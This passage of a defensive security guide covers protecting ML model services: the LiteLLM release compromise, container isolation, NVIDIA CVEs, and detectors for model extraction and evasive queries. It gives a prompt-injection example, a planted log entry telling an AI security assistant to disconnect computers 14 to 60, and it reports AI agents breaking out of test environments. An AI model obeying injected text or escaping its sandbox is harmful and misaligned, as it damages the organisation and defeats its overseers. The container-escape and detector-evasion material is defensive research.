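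Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: every step of the build shared one environment, the publishing credentials were stored there as fixed secrets, and LiteLLM hadn't tied Trivy to a particular version. A scanner needs to read code, but this one could also read the credentials for publishing it. The example organisation would repeat the mistake if it ran a scanner on the machine that holds its model-signing key.

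LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* release notes describe a pipeline rebuilt with isolated environments and short-lived credentials. In October, an attacker got through it by another route. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the steps:

1. On 27 May, someone at the company accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Colleagues removed the file quickly but never revoked the key.
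2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. There they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation.
3. With that token, the attacker ran programs in the build system that collected more credentials, including tokens for two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to change the release program but couldn't get the change approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement.
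5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The platform needed the token only to let its agents propose code changes. A service account limited to proposing changes would have given the attacker far less access. The owner's token also let the attacker bypass MFA, because GitHub had issued it after login and didn't require a second factor again, even for sensitive actions.

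Two-person approval failed because the system treated each token as a separate person. Normally, a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve each release. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Wang points out that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway, though this would have left more conspicuous log entries. The stricter rule might therefore have given more time to detect the attack, but a control that one administrator can turn off doesn't protect against the theft of that administrator's credentials. In the example, turning off the approval check should require two people with hardware keys, as a release does.

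LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was therefore valid, and checking it did not protect customers. The company noticed the release after about 80 minutes and had it removed from PyPI and its container store within another hour and a half. The security company Wiz estimated that the version was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

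The case also weakens a common argument for short-lived publishing credentials. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway, explains that none of its maintainers holds a PyPI token and that only its build workflow can publish. It concludes that an attacker can't use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package. This holds if the account can't alter or trigger the workflow, but LiteLLM's attacker had an account that could do both.

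Customers make simpler mistakes with the same software. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the cloud security company Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. The scan covered only exposed gateways, so the share among all installations is probably lower. A separate bug that LiteLLM reported in March could copy users' API keys into its logs and traces in plain text. Anyone allowed to read those records could then use the keys, including an auditor whose role was meant to be read-only.

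### The confused deputy

Access control can also fail when only the rightful owners hold the credentials. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder contained the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them.

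Prompt injection can put the assistant in the example in the same position. Suppose an intruder controls one employee's account, which can't disconnect anything, and writes in a log entry that computers 14 to 60 are infected and the assistant must isolate them at once. If the assistant follows this instruction, the response service receives a valid token from a program that is allowed to request isolation.

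A stricter role for the assistant would help only by removing a function that the organisation wants. One better remedy is to make the program act with the rights of the person it is serving. If an analyst asks the assistant for something, the system can allow only

P(assistant) ∩ P(analyst),

the permissions that both have. An analyst with clearance 1 then can't use the assistant to summarise the legal department's logs. But nobody is asking when the assistant investigates an alert by itself, and the system can't reliably tell which text led to a request. The intersection also does nothing if the analyst is allowed to disconnect computers and the malicious entry is among the logs the analyst asked about.

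The organisation therefore still needs fixed limits outside the model, such as the rule that an analyst must approve any disconnections beyond five an hour. The response service should enforce that rule, since the assistant might follow an instruction to ignore its own limits. Two more rules would help:

- The response service never disconnects servers on a protected list, such as those that handle logins, without approval.
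- It reconnects a computer after an hour unless an analyst has confirmed the disconnection.

With only the hourly limit, a misled assistant could disconnect 40 computers during an eight-hour night. Adding automatic reconnection would ensure that no more than five of the 2,000 were offline at once without an analyst's agreement, however convincing the malicious text was. When the assistant requests more disconnections, the analyst should see the original log entries beside its summary, because the summary may repeat the intruder's false claims.

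An intruder can still exploit these limits. Five requests to disconnect healthy computers use up the hour's allowance, so the assistant's next request has to wait for an analyst, even if it is for an infected computer. Automatic reconnection has a similar drawback, because an infected computer returns to the network after an hour if nobody has looked at the alert. An organisation with no analysts on duty at night might reasonably choose a longer period and accept that more healthy computers could stay offline until morning.

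## Isolating model services in containers

Access rules grant each program permissions on the assumption that it runs the code its developers wrote. If a malicious file exploits a bug in the feature extractor, the attacker's code runs with the extractor's permissions, alongside everything else on the machine. Container isolation limits what that code can see, how many resources it can use and what it can connect to.

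### How Linux makes a container

A Linux container is an ordinary process restricted by several separate features of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Software such as Docker starts the process and sets up these restrictions.

Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. Linux has separate namespaces for process numbers, mounted files, network interfaces, shared memory and user accounts. A file parser with its own namespaces can't list the classifier's processes or open its files, because those names don't exist inside the container. But it could still use up all the machine's memory. Control groups (cgroups) prevent this by limiting memory, processor time and the number of processes. Suppose an attacker sends a small compressed file that unpacks to hundreds of gigabytes. If the parser has a 2 GB memory limit, the kernel stops the parser and the classifier keeps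 running.

Linux also divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into about 40 capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. Docker gives a container 14 of them by default. A file parser needs none, so the team can remove them all.

Programs use system calls to request kernel services, such as opening a file. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a system-call filter (seccomp) blocks those a program doesn't need. Docker's default filter blocks only about 44, and Kubernetes applies no filter unless an administrator turns one on. A team can write a stricter filter by recording the calls a file parser makes on a varied set of files and allowing only those, but an unusual, harmless file may then crash the parser.

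User mapping turns root inside the container into an ordinary user outside it, so a process that breaks out has no special rights on the host. It's still better to run the parser as a non-root user inside the container, because root there can use parts of the kernel that ordinary users can't. A read-only file system stops an intruder from altering the program or leaving tools that survive a restart. The parser needs somewhere to unpack files, so the team can give it a small area in memory.

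### Why the shared kernel remains exposed

The kernel enforces all these restrictions, but the restricted program must still call that kernel to do its work. According to the security guide for gVisor, a project that makes a stronger kind of sandbox, the restrictions leave fewer places to attack but still rely on one large kernel for enforcement. A bug in any permitted system call can be enough to let the program escape its container. A 2022 flaw called Dirty Pipe let ordinary users write to files they were only allowed to read, using system calls that Docker's default filter permits.

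*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024 and attributes such escapes mainly to the shared kernel. But only three of the seven came from kernel bugs. The other four came from bugs in the software that prepares or starts containers, and this software usually runs as root on the host. An organisation that promptly updates its kernels but not this software is still exposed to escapes.

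### Stronger boundaries and what they cost

gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This program, called the Sentry, handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host, which a filter enforces. An attacker who takes over the container then needs a bug in the Sentry and usually another in the part of the host kernel that the filter leaves open. The Sentry doesn't support every Linux system call. According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), fewer programs therefore run in gVisor than in Docker. gVisor replies that most of the missing calls are alternatives to ones it supports, and that most software switches to these automatically.

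Kata Containers runs each container, or each Kubernetes pod, in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An intruder who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda service, also creates small virtual machines, but with very few virtual devices. Both rely on the host's kernel for some of their work, and Moore and Zenla cite attacks that exploited this reliance.

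| | What separates the program from the host | GPU support | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container (Docker) | restrictions in the shared kernel | yes, through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | a second kernel and a filter | selected NVIDIA cards and driver versions | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers | a separate kernel and a hypervisor | a whole GPU assigned to the virtual machine | 1.9 s |
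| Firecracker | a separate kernel and a hypervisor with few devices | none | 2.4 s |

The start-up times are from Moore and Zenla, who measured the whole process except downloading the container image. They work for Edera, which sells a competing product, but their figures are still useful for comparing the other systems with each other. In a test of pure calculation, Docker, gVisor and Kata were within 0.4% of one another. Firecracker was half as fast, probably because the software managing it didn't use all four processor cores properly. The differences were much larger for programs that often call the kernel. A simple web-server test took 15 milliseconds in Docker and 220 in gVisor, and compiling the Linux kernel took at least one and a half times as long in gVisor or Kata as in Docker.

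In other tests, too, the slowdown from isolation depended on the workload. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents running in gVisor at a healthcare company, reports 2 to 5 milliseconds more for each new network connection and 20–40% slower file reads. Neither mattered much there, because the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a study of confidential containers on Arm processors, Kata had the lowest web-server throughput at almost every file size.

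Ordinary containers also slow programs down. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter way to confine programs, tested Redis, a fast in-memory database, on a laptop processor. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its speed without a container. Redis exchanges huge numbers of tiny messages, so a classifier that spends most of its time calculating would probably slow down less.

Start-up overhead matters little for services that run for days. In *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler*, Woirhaye, Faticanti and colleagues (2026) measured 1,401 combinations of software and workload. They found that most of the difference in energy use between environments came from starting and stopping them, and that less than a second of computation was enough to offset it. They didn't test gVisor or Kata, and on Firecracker they ran only unikernels, which are programs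 built together with the few parts of a kernel they need.

Memory can be a bigger constraint. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs code written by its models. One server holds up to 3,200 containers but only 800 Firecracker machines. DeepSeek uses containers for most software tasks and Firecracker for security-sensitive ones. The example organisation has only a handful of services, so this fourfold difference wouldn't affect it.

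### Why model services are hard to isolate

Model services often need a GPU, and the GPU's driver runs inside the host's kernel. An ordinary container must be able to call that driver directly. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that gVisor forwards these calls to the host driver almost unchanged, so a bug in a forwarded function stays exploitable from inside the sandbox. gVisor blocks functions it doesn't support. The call format can change with any driver release, so each version of gVisor works only with certain driver versions. A team may have to wait for a new gVisor version before installing a driver update, even an urgent one.

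A virtual machine can take control of a whole GPU and run its own copy of the driver, so a driver bug first exposes the virtual machine's kernel. Firecracker can't do this because it lacks the necessary hardware connection. NVIDIA's small-VM sandboxes switch to QEMU, a larger and more general program, when they need a GPU (NVIDIA, *Sandbox Compute Drivers*). *MaLV-OS* (2025) measured an average performance loss of 13% from assigning a GPU this way in training tests, and more for recent models on faster GPUs, whereas earlier studies found almost no loss. The *MaLV-OS* tests trained image models, so a team running a language model should measure the loss on its own model.

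Several services can also share one GPU. VG and PS (2025) note in *GPU-Virt-Bench* that only high-end data-centre GPUs can be divided in hardware, using a feature called Multi-Instance GPU, and that other cards rely on software to keep users apart. Multi-Instance GPU is difficult to combine with gVisor, which doesn't expose the device files that the feature mainly uses.

Machine-learning images are often several gigabytes because they include the framework, GPU libraries and many Python packages. A large image gives an intruder more tools, and each package can have its own vulnerabilities. Large images are also slow to download. In DeepSeek's tests, jobs took 1.7 times as long when whole images were fetched in advance as when parts were loaded on demand. Teams are tempted to use the same large image for every service, which would give the file parser training code and a GPU library it never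 uses.

Model servers often pass large arrays between their processes through shared memory, because copying them is slow. A container normally has a small private area for this. When a service runs out, giving the container a larger private area solves the problem safely. People online often recommend sharing the host's area instead, but this may let other programs on the machine read or change the data.

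Model files from outside sources need their own container. Even a signed file can exploit a bug in the program that loads it, and an older file may be a pickle, which can run code when loaded. The team can open the file in a temporary container with no network access or credentials, convert it to a data-only format such as safetensors, and then delete the container.

### Flaws in NVIDIA's container and model-server software

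The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to a GPU. When a container starts, parts of the toolkit run on the host with high privileges to set up communication between the container and the host's GPU driver. Flaws in the toolkit have repeatedly let malicious container images take control of the host.

CVE-2024-0132, disclosed in September 2024, was a race condition in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked an item before using it, and a malicious image could change the item in between. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.16.2. In CVE-2025-23266, from July 2025, a privileged helper on the host accepted settings from the image it was preparing, so the image could make the helper run an attacker's code. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), which reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin, lists a severity of 9.0 out of 10 and gives version 1.17.8 as the fix. Users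 who couldn't update immediately could turn off the helper.

Wiz, which discovered the 2025 flaw, warns in its report *NVIDIAScape* that the greatest danger is on cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. One customer could read or alter the models of all the others on the same machine. Even a server that can't be reached from the internet is at risk, because the attack arrives inside the image. For an organisation that builds its own images, the most important question is who can add or replace one. gVisor restricts the program inside a container, so a team shouldn't count on it to protect against flaws in a helper that runs outside. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, rather than relying on containers alone.

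Another race condition, CVE-2026-24260, followed in 2026. It affects toolkit versions up to 1.19.0, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives 1.19.1 as the fixed version. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists a severity of 8.5 and a publication date of 1 July. A team that installed the 2025 fix but has not updated the toolkit since is therefore vulnerable to the new flaw.

The 2025 flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server were in the model service itself, and attackers could combine three bugs to take over the server without logging in. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), one bug let a request write past the end of a block of memory. The Zero Day Initiative traces another to a missing check on data loaded from shared memory, and a third to an error message that revealed sensitive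 information.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* says an attacker who exploited flaws in the Triton server could steal models, read data, change the server's answers and move further into the network. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* reports that versions before 25.07 are affected. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a patch on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*. For those 81 days, customers had no patch and could protect themselves only by limiting who could connect to Triton and what it could reach.

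NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) from September covers a later fix for another shared-memory flaw that could crash the server. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists Triton among the products that needed an update that month.

### A configuration for the example organisation

The organisation uses a separate container for each of four jobs, because each job meets different attackers and needs different data.

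| Container | Where it runs | Accepts connections from | May connect to |
|---|---|---|---|
| File parser | gVisor, on its own machine | intake service | classifier |
| Classifier | ordinary container, on a second machine | file parser | alert service; HSM at start-up |
| Assistant | protected virtual machine on the rented server | nothing | alert service; response service; HSM at start-up |
| Retraining | ordinary container, on a third machine, running once a week | nothing | training-data store; release store |

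The intake service is a small program that receives items from the sensors over encrypted connections and decrypts them, so the parser never holds a private key. The alert service stores scores and the numbers they are based on, and supplies the assistant with logs related to an alert.

All four containers run as a non-root user with no capabilities, a read-only file system, a system-call filter and a memory limit. None can reach the internet. The team downloads updates on another machine, builds and signs new images there, and replaces the running containers. This takes more work than letting each service update itself, but without internet access an intruder can't fetch tools or send out data directly. The parser has no credentials, and the other three have only their own service identities.

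The parser runs in gVisor because it reads attackers' files and needs no GPU. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) describes how Dangerzone, a tool that converts suspicious documents into safe ones, similarly runs the conversion in gVisor to reduce its access to the Linux kernel. The classifier also runs without a GPU, so the rented server is the only machine that needs NVIDIA's toolkit.

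*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that capable AI agents broke out of several companies' test environments in 2026, and that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA then issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives guidance on hardening such environments. The organisation should therefore enforce the assistant's network rules outside its virtual machine, where neither the model nor an intruder can change them.

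Segmentation divides a network so that each part can reach only what it needs. Without it, four containers have 12 possible one-way connections between them. This configuration permits only one, from the parser to the classifier. DeepSeek's platform follows the same principle at a much larger scale, where its trusted GPU servers and the sandboxes that run untrusted code can communicate only through a single service.

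In Kubernetes, any pod can connect to any other by default. The team first adds a rule that denies all traffic and then permits each connection in the table, on one port and in one direction. There are three common mistakes to avoid:

- Containers in the same pod share a network namespace, so rules between pods don't separate them. Each of the four needs its own pod.
- Kubernetes accepts network rules even if the installed network software doesn't enforce them.
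- Many example rules let every pod look up internet names, and an attacker can hide data in those lookups. The parser doesn't need them.

Many cloud machines can request credentials from a special local address. A container that reaches it may obtain the whole machine's permissions, so the rented server also needs to block containers from that address.

### What an intruder in the file parser could reach

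An attacker could email a file that exploits a bug in the parser to run their own code there. They could then read whatever passes through the parser, including employees' confidential documents. They could also read the extraction program and learn which features the classifier uses.

Attackers who compromise the parser's container can't read the weights, labels, logs or encryption keys, because none of these are in that container and no permitted connection leads to them. This is the main advantage of running the parser separately from the classifier.

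The parser can still send data to the classifier, so the format of that data matters. The classifier accepts an item number and exactly 2,568 four-byte numbers (10,272 bytes), and rejects anything else. This simple format leaves little room for bugs. If the developers had used pickle to send the numbers, the intruder could have run code in the classifier too.

The classifier sends its scores only to the alert service, never back to the parser. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled the parser could query the model freely and use the scores to build a copy. If the intruder also controlled an employee's computer, they might still learn whether the organisation blocks a particular file, but they would get only one yes or no per file.

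Isolation doesn't stop the intruder from sending false numbers about the files. These can make malware look harmless, or make ordinary software look malicious and flood the analysts with alerts. They also go into the data for the next week's training. The organisation could process a random 1% of files again in a fresh parser and compare the results, which should be identical. If the intruder falsified the results for 100 files, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a single file it would be only 1%. The check also fails on the file that carried the exploit, because that file would take over the second parser as well.

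Replacing the parser regularly limits how long a break-in lasts. If a million items arrive each day and the host starts a new parser after every 1,000, it replaces the parser about every 86 seconds. Each start-up takes 0.68 seconds, so the 1,000 start-ups take less than 12 minutes a day in total. The host can start each new parser before stopping the old one, so no file has to wait. The host must do the replacing, since an intruder could make the parser ignore a request to stop. The attacker can get back in by sending the file again, but each attempt gives the organisation another chance to notice.

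An intruder who also escapes from gVisor controls the parser's machine but finds no weights there, because the classifier runs on another machine. The network equipment or the virtual machines' host should enforce the connection rules as well, because an intruder with root access can remove any rules that the parser's own machine enforces. If the parser and classifier shared a machine, the intruder could read the classifier's weights from memory, so running the parser in Kata or another virtual machine would be worth the extra overhead.

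### Signs of failed isolation

Teams often loosen a container's restrictions to solve an urgent problem and never restore them. For example, when a service can't read a device, someone may turn on privileged mode, which removes most of the restrictions. An assessor should therefore inspect the running containers as well as the configuration files.

| Sign | Why it matters | How to check |
|---|---|---|
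| Privileged mode | the container gets all capabilities and access to the host's devices | look for `privileged: true` in the running configuration; in an ordinary container, the `CapEff` line in `/proc/self/status` should contain only zeros |
| A mounted host socket, such as `docker.sock` or `containerd.sock` | anyone who can use it can start a new privileged container | list every mount and look for these names, including inside mounted folders |
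| Credentials shared between services | an intruder in one service can act as another | compare hashes of the credentials, then revoke one on a test system and see which services stop working |
| Host namespaces | the container can see the host's processes, network or shared memory | look for `hostPID`, `hostNetwork` and `hostIPC` set to `true` |
| Root without user mapping | a process that escapes is root on the host | start a harmless process in the container and check which user owns it on the host |
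| No system-call filter | the whole kernel interface is open to attack | in an ordinary container, the `Seccomp` line in `/proc/self/status` should show 2 |
| An ordinary container where the team expected gVisor | the parser calls the host's kernel directly | compare the kernel version inside the container with the host's; they should differ |
| Network rules that have no effect | an intruder can reach the logs or the internet | try to connect from the parser to the log store, a public address and a name-lookup server; all three attempts should fail |
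| An outdated Container Toolkit | a malicious image may be able to take over the host | check the version installed on every GPU host; it should be at least 1.19.1 |

During the network test, the assessor should also connect from the parser to the classifier, which should succeed. If that connection fails too, the test program or the network may be broken, and the assessor cannot conclude from the other failures that the rules work. The assessor should repeat the test after any change to the cluster's network software.

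## Monitoring model services for abnormal behaviour

An intruder confined to the file parser can still send the classifier false numbers. Access rules allow this because the parser has to send numbers to the classifier. Monitoring can reveal attacks that the other layers allow, because it compares what a service does with what the organisation expects. Those expectations have to be set beforehand, and the NCSC advises teams to know what normal inputs to their model look like and to set criteria for abnormal ones.

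### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | Attacks it can reveal | Attacks it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| System calls and network connections | an intruder running code in a container, or sending data out | an evasive file, which the service handles like any other |
| Logins and use of permissions | a stolen credential, or an insider copying weights | someone who uses a stolen session for its owner's normal work |
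| Patterns of queries | model extraction, repeated probing, a flood of requests | one evasive file that the attacker prepared elsewhere |
| The model's inputs, outputs and accuracy | a replaced model, a changed threshold, crude poisoning | poisoning that hides one rare malware family |

An attack can appear in several monitoring records at different times. If someone uses a stolen administrator credential to replace the classifier, the permission records show it at once, while the model's outputs may take hours to look odd.

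### What to log and how to protect the logs

For each file, the example organisation records the time, the sensor, the file's hash, the model release, the threshold and the score. It also keeps the 2,568 numbers from the feature extractor, so that an investigator can rerun the classifier and check whether it gives the same score. These numbers take up 10,272 bytes per file, so a million files a day need about 10 GB of storage, or just under 1 TB over 90 days.

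The assistant's logs should include the text it read, its answer and every request it made to another program. The HSM and the identity server record each key and token they release. NSA also recommends watching for changes to the model's architecture and settings, and for attempts to collect its answers in bulk. System calls are too numerous to keep in full, so the team stores summaries and keeps the full record only around an alarm. None of these logs should contain passwords or keys, as LiteLLM's logging bug showed.

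Intruders often try to delete the evidence, so each service should immediately send its log entries to a log server on another machine, using an account that can add entries but can't change or remove them. The people who administer the model service shouldn't administer the log server.

A running hash, like the one attestation uses for software components, can reveal changes to old log entries. The log server adds each new entry to the hash, and every minute it signs the latest value and sends it to the auditor's computer. If someone changes an old entry, the log no longer matches the hash values the auditor holds.

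The hash protects only what is already in the log. An intruder who controls a service can still write false new entries or stop sending entries. Numbering the entries reveals gaps. If the service also sends a short "still running" message every minute, a missing message should raise an alarm. The October guidance on AI agents from NIST, NSA and CISA lists monitoring and securing the monitors as separate practices.

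### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with impressive error rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 1999. If a share p of events belongs to an attack, the detector catches a share d of those, and its false-positive rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

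Suppose that a model service receives a million requests a day, 100 of which belong to an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of the attack requests with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, which are 0.1% of the other 999,900 requests. Only about 9% of its alarms are real.

Even if the detector caught all 100 attack requests, the share of alarms that are real would still be 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 99 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless requests, so its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. At five minutes per alarm, that lower rate would reduce the analysts' work from about 92 hours a day to about 17.

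Grouping alarms by computer can achieve a similar improvement without a new detector. Spread evenly over 2,000 computers, 1,000 false alarms a day average half an alarm per computer. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that a given computer gets five or more in a day is about 0.02%, so the team would see one such computer about every three days. If all 100 attack requests came from one computer, it would have 99 alarms and stand out clearly.

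False alarms come in bursts, such as when a software update reaches every computer in the same hour. An attacker who sends one request from each of 100 computers would also stay below the per-computer limit. The team should therefore group alarms in other ways too, such as by user account, destination and file signer. A second detector may also help, depending on how often both make the same mistakes, which the team has to test.

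### System calls and network connections

Iacovazzi and Raza (2023), in *Ensemble of Random and Isolation Forests for Graph-Based Intrusion Detection in Containers*, describe a detector that runs on the host and never looks inside the containers. It works in four steps:

1. It records a container's system calls for ten seconds and counts how often each type of call directly follows each other type.
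2. It treats these counts as a map of paths between calls, takes random walks through the map, and summarises their shapes in 15 numbers.
3. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, estimates which known application the numbers resemble.
4. For each application, an isolation forest checks whether those estimates look normal. It splits the data at random again and again. An unusual case ends up alone after few splits, so a short path means a high anomaly score.

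The detector accepts behaviour that fits exactly one known application and raises an alarm if it fits none or several. Because the training data contained no attacks, the detector can in principle find new ones.

The researchers tested it on three applications, each with a hidden cryptocurrency miner and with a backdoor for remote control. They also used another group's recordings of attacks on a database.

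| Attack | Ten-second periods flagged |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency miner | 88–100% |
| Backdoor | 66–86% |
| Remote shell on the database server | 97% |
| Escape from the database container | 77% |
| Password guessing against the database | 49% |

The false-positive rate was 2.4% on the database recordings and between 3.6% and 7.1% on the three applications. A day has 8,640 ten-second periods, so each container would raise between 207 and 613 false alarms a day. The data-analysis application's rate of 4.5% gives 389 a day. If errors were independent, requiring three flagged periods in a row would cut that to fewer than one, and it would almost certainly still catch a backdoor that stayed active for ten minutes. However, a nightly backup that looks strange for one period will probably look strange for the next 50, so its errors would not be independent.

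The backdoor and the miner ran throughout each experiment, so the study provides little evidence about an intruder who needs only a few seconds. The study also leaves attacks on the detector itself for later work.

Newer tools such as Falco and Tetragon attach small programs to the kernel and compare each event with written rules. This suits the example's containers because the team has already restricted them tightly. The file parser never needs to start another program, and it may connect only to the classifier. One rule can therefore raise an alarm whenever the parser starts a program, and another whenever it attempts a blocked connection. Both rules should produce few false alarms, but neither detects an intruder who only changes the numbers sent to the classifier.

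Because the parser runs in gVisor, a monitor on the host mostly records gVisor's own system calls. The team has to collect the parser's calls from gVisor, which can pass them to a monitoring program.

### Logins and permissions

Programs are easier to monitor than people because their behaviour is more repetitive. The classifier requests a key from the HSM only when it starts, so a request at any other time should trigger an alarm, even if the credential is valid. The team can list the normal combinations of service, action, object and machine, and investigate every new one.

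People vary more, so a score works better than a fixed list. One simple method estimates how unusual each feature of a login is and adds the results:

surprise = −Σ log₂ pⱼ

For each feature j, pⱼ is the estimated probability of the observed value. The method adds one to every count so that a value it has not seen before does not get a probability of zero.

Suppose Maria has logged in 200 times, 198 of them during the day. She used her own laptop 196 times, another company computer four times and never an unknown device. For a login at 03:00 from an unknown device, the estimated probabilities are 3/202 for the time and 1/203 for the device. The surprise is 6.1 + 7.7 = 13.8. For a daytime login from her own laptop, it is less than 0.1.

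The method treats time and device as independent, so it exaggerates the surprise when Maria travels and both change together. It also gives a low score to an attacker who has taken over her laptop and works during the day.

The team should raise an alarm every time someone takes one of the most powerful actions, such as changing a role, exporting weights or switching off an approval rule, without first testing whether it is statistically unusual. An immediate alarm to a second person might have exposed the October attack on LiteLLM before the malicious release.

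A fake key planted in a configuration file can expose an intruder who is searching for credentials. No program has a reason to use the key, so any attempt to use it is almost certainly an attack or an administrator's mistake. The malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM collected every credential they could find, so a planted key could have revealed the theft if the attackers had tried to use it.

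### Queries that try to copy the model

A single query in an extraction attack may look ordinary, so detectors examine many together. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance between each of a client's queries and that client's earlier ones. For harmless queries, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, so PRADA raises an alarm when a client's distances do not.

PRADA detected all the earlier attacks it was tested on, with no false alarms at a suitable setting. On a model that recognised handwritten digits, it flagged one well-known attack after 120 queries, though a slower attack took 5,560. An attacker who knew how PRADA worked would have needed at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one. But PRADA examines one client at a time, so it can miss queries spread over many accounts. It also gave many false alarms on a series of photographs of the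 same road sign.

Later papers report more weaknesses in PRADA. In *ES Attack* (2020), it detected none of the 300,000 artificial images analysed. *D-ADD* (2025) concludes that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting general attempts to copy what a model does. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that, on text queries, PRADA flagged 51.6% of harmless users and only 49.0% of attackers.

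Liu and colleagues propose comparing groups of queries instead. Their detector turns the meaning of each query into a list of numbers. It then compares 1,500 incoming queries with groups of past harmless queries by calculating

D = A(new, new) + A(past, past) − 2A(new, past)

where A is the average similarity between queries in the two groups. If the groups come from the same kind of traffic, D is close to zero. The team sets the alarm level by comparing harmless groups with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

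Tests covered 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. The detector flagged 0.3% of harmless groups of queries and every group containing only attack queries. It flagged 93.7% of groups when attack queries made up 10% of the group, but only 59% when they made up 5%. In a separate test with 5% attack queries, detection fell from 74.4% with groups of 1,500 to 1.2% with groups of 100.

They also tried attackers who chose their queries to avoid detection. In one test, this lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the stolen model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. The researchers say that stronger attackers could do better.

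A million daily queries would make 667 groups of 1,500, with about two false alarms a day. But an attacker who sent 1,000 queries evenly through the day would contribute only one or two to each group, or 0.1%, far below the 5% level at which the detector already performs poorly. Grouping queries by customer would raise the attacker's share, although 1,000 queries from one customer wouldn't fill a single group. The method would suit a vendor that sells access to a language model. To use it for malware, a team would need a different measure of similarity and new tests.

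### Queries that search for an evasive file

An attacker who searches for an evasive input by trial and error usually sends many slightly different versions of it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing past queries and looking for this similarity. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) did this with short fingerprints, which made it fast enough for large numbers of images. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, and when it rejected every query it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded.

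In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later tested Blacklight and three similar defences against attacks that adapted to the detector. For each defence and dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. Changing Blacklight's settings forced attackers to send more queries but didn't stop the attacks, and the researchers estimated that the extra queries would cost only $1 to $18 on commercial services.

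One of the four defences detects malware on industrial devices. An ordinary attack succeeded against it 91% of the time, and three adapted attacks reached 100% after an average of 615 to 985 queries. These attacks changed a program's bytes as if they were the pixels of an image, so some of the resulting files might not run. Even so, the test gives little reason to rely on such a detector.

Better settings can also improve these defences only up to a point. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper bounds on the detection rates of a broad class of these defences. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but flags more harmless queries. This is a serious drawback in malware detection, where harmless files are often similar. Two versions of the same program may differ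 by a few bytes, and an update can cause all 2,000 computers to send the same file.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds randomness to the similarity check and reports that this forces the 2023 attack to make larger changes. However, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a new attack on image models that Blacklight never detected, although Blacklight caught between 95% and 100% of the competing attacks.

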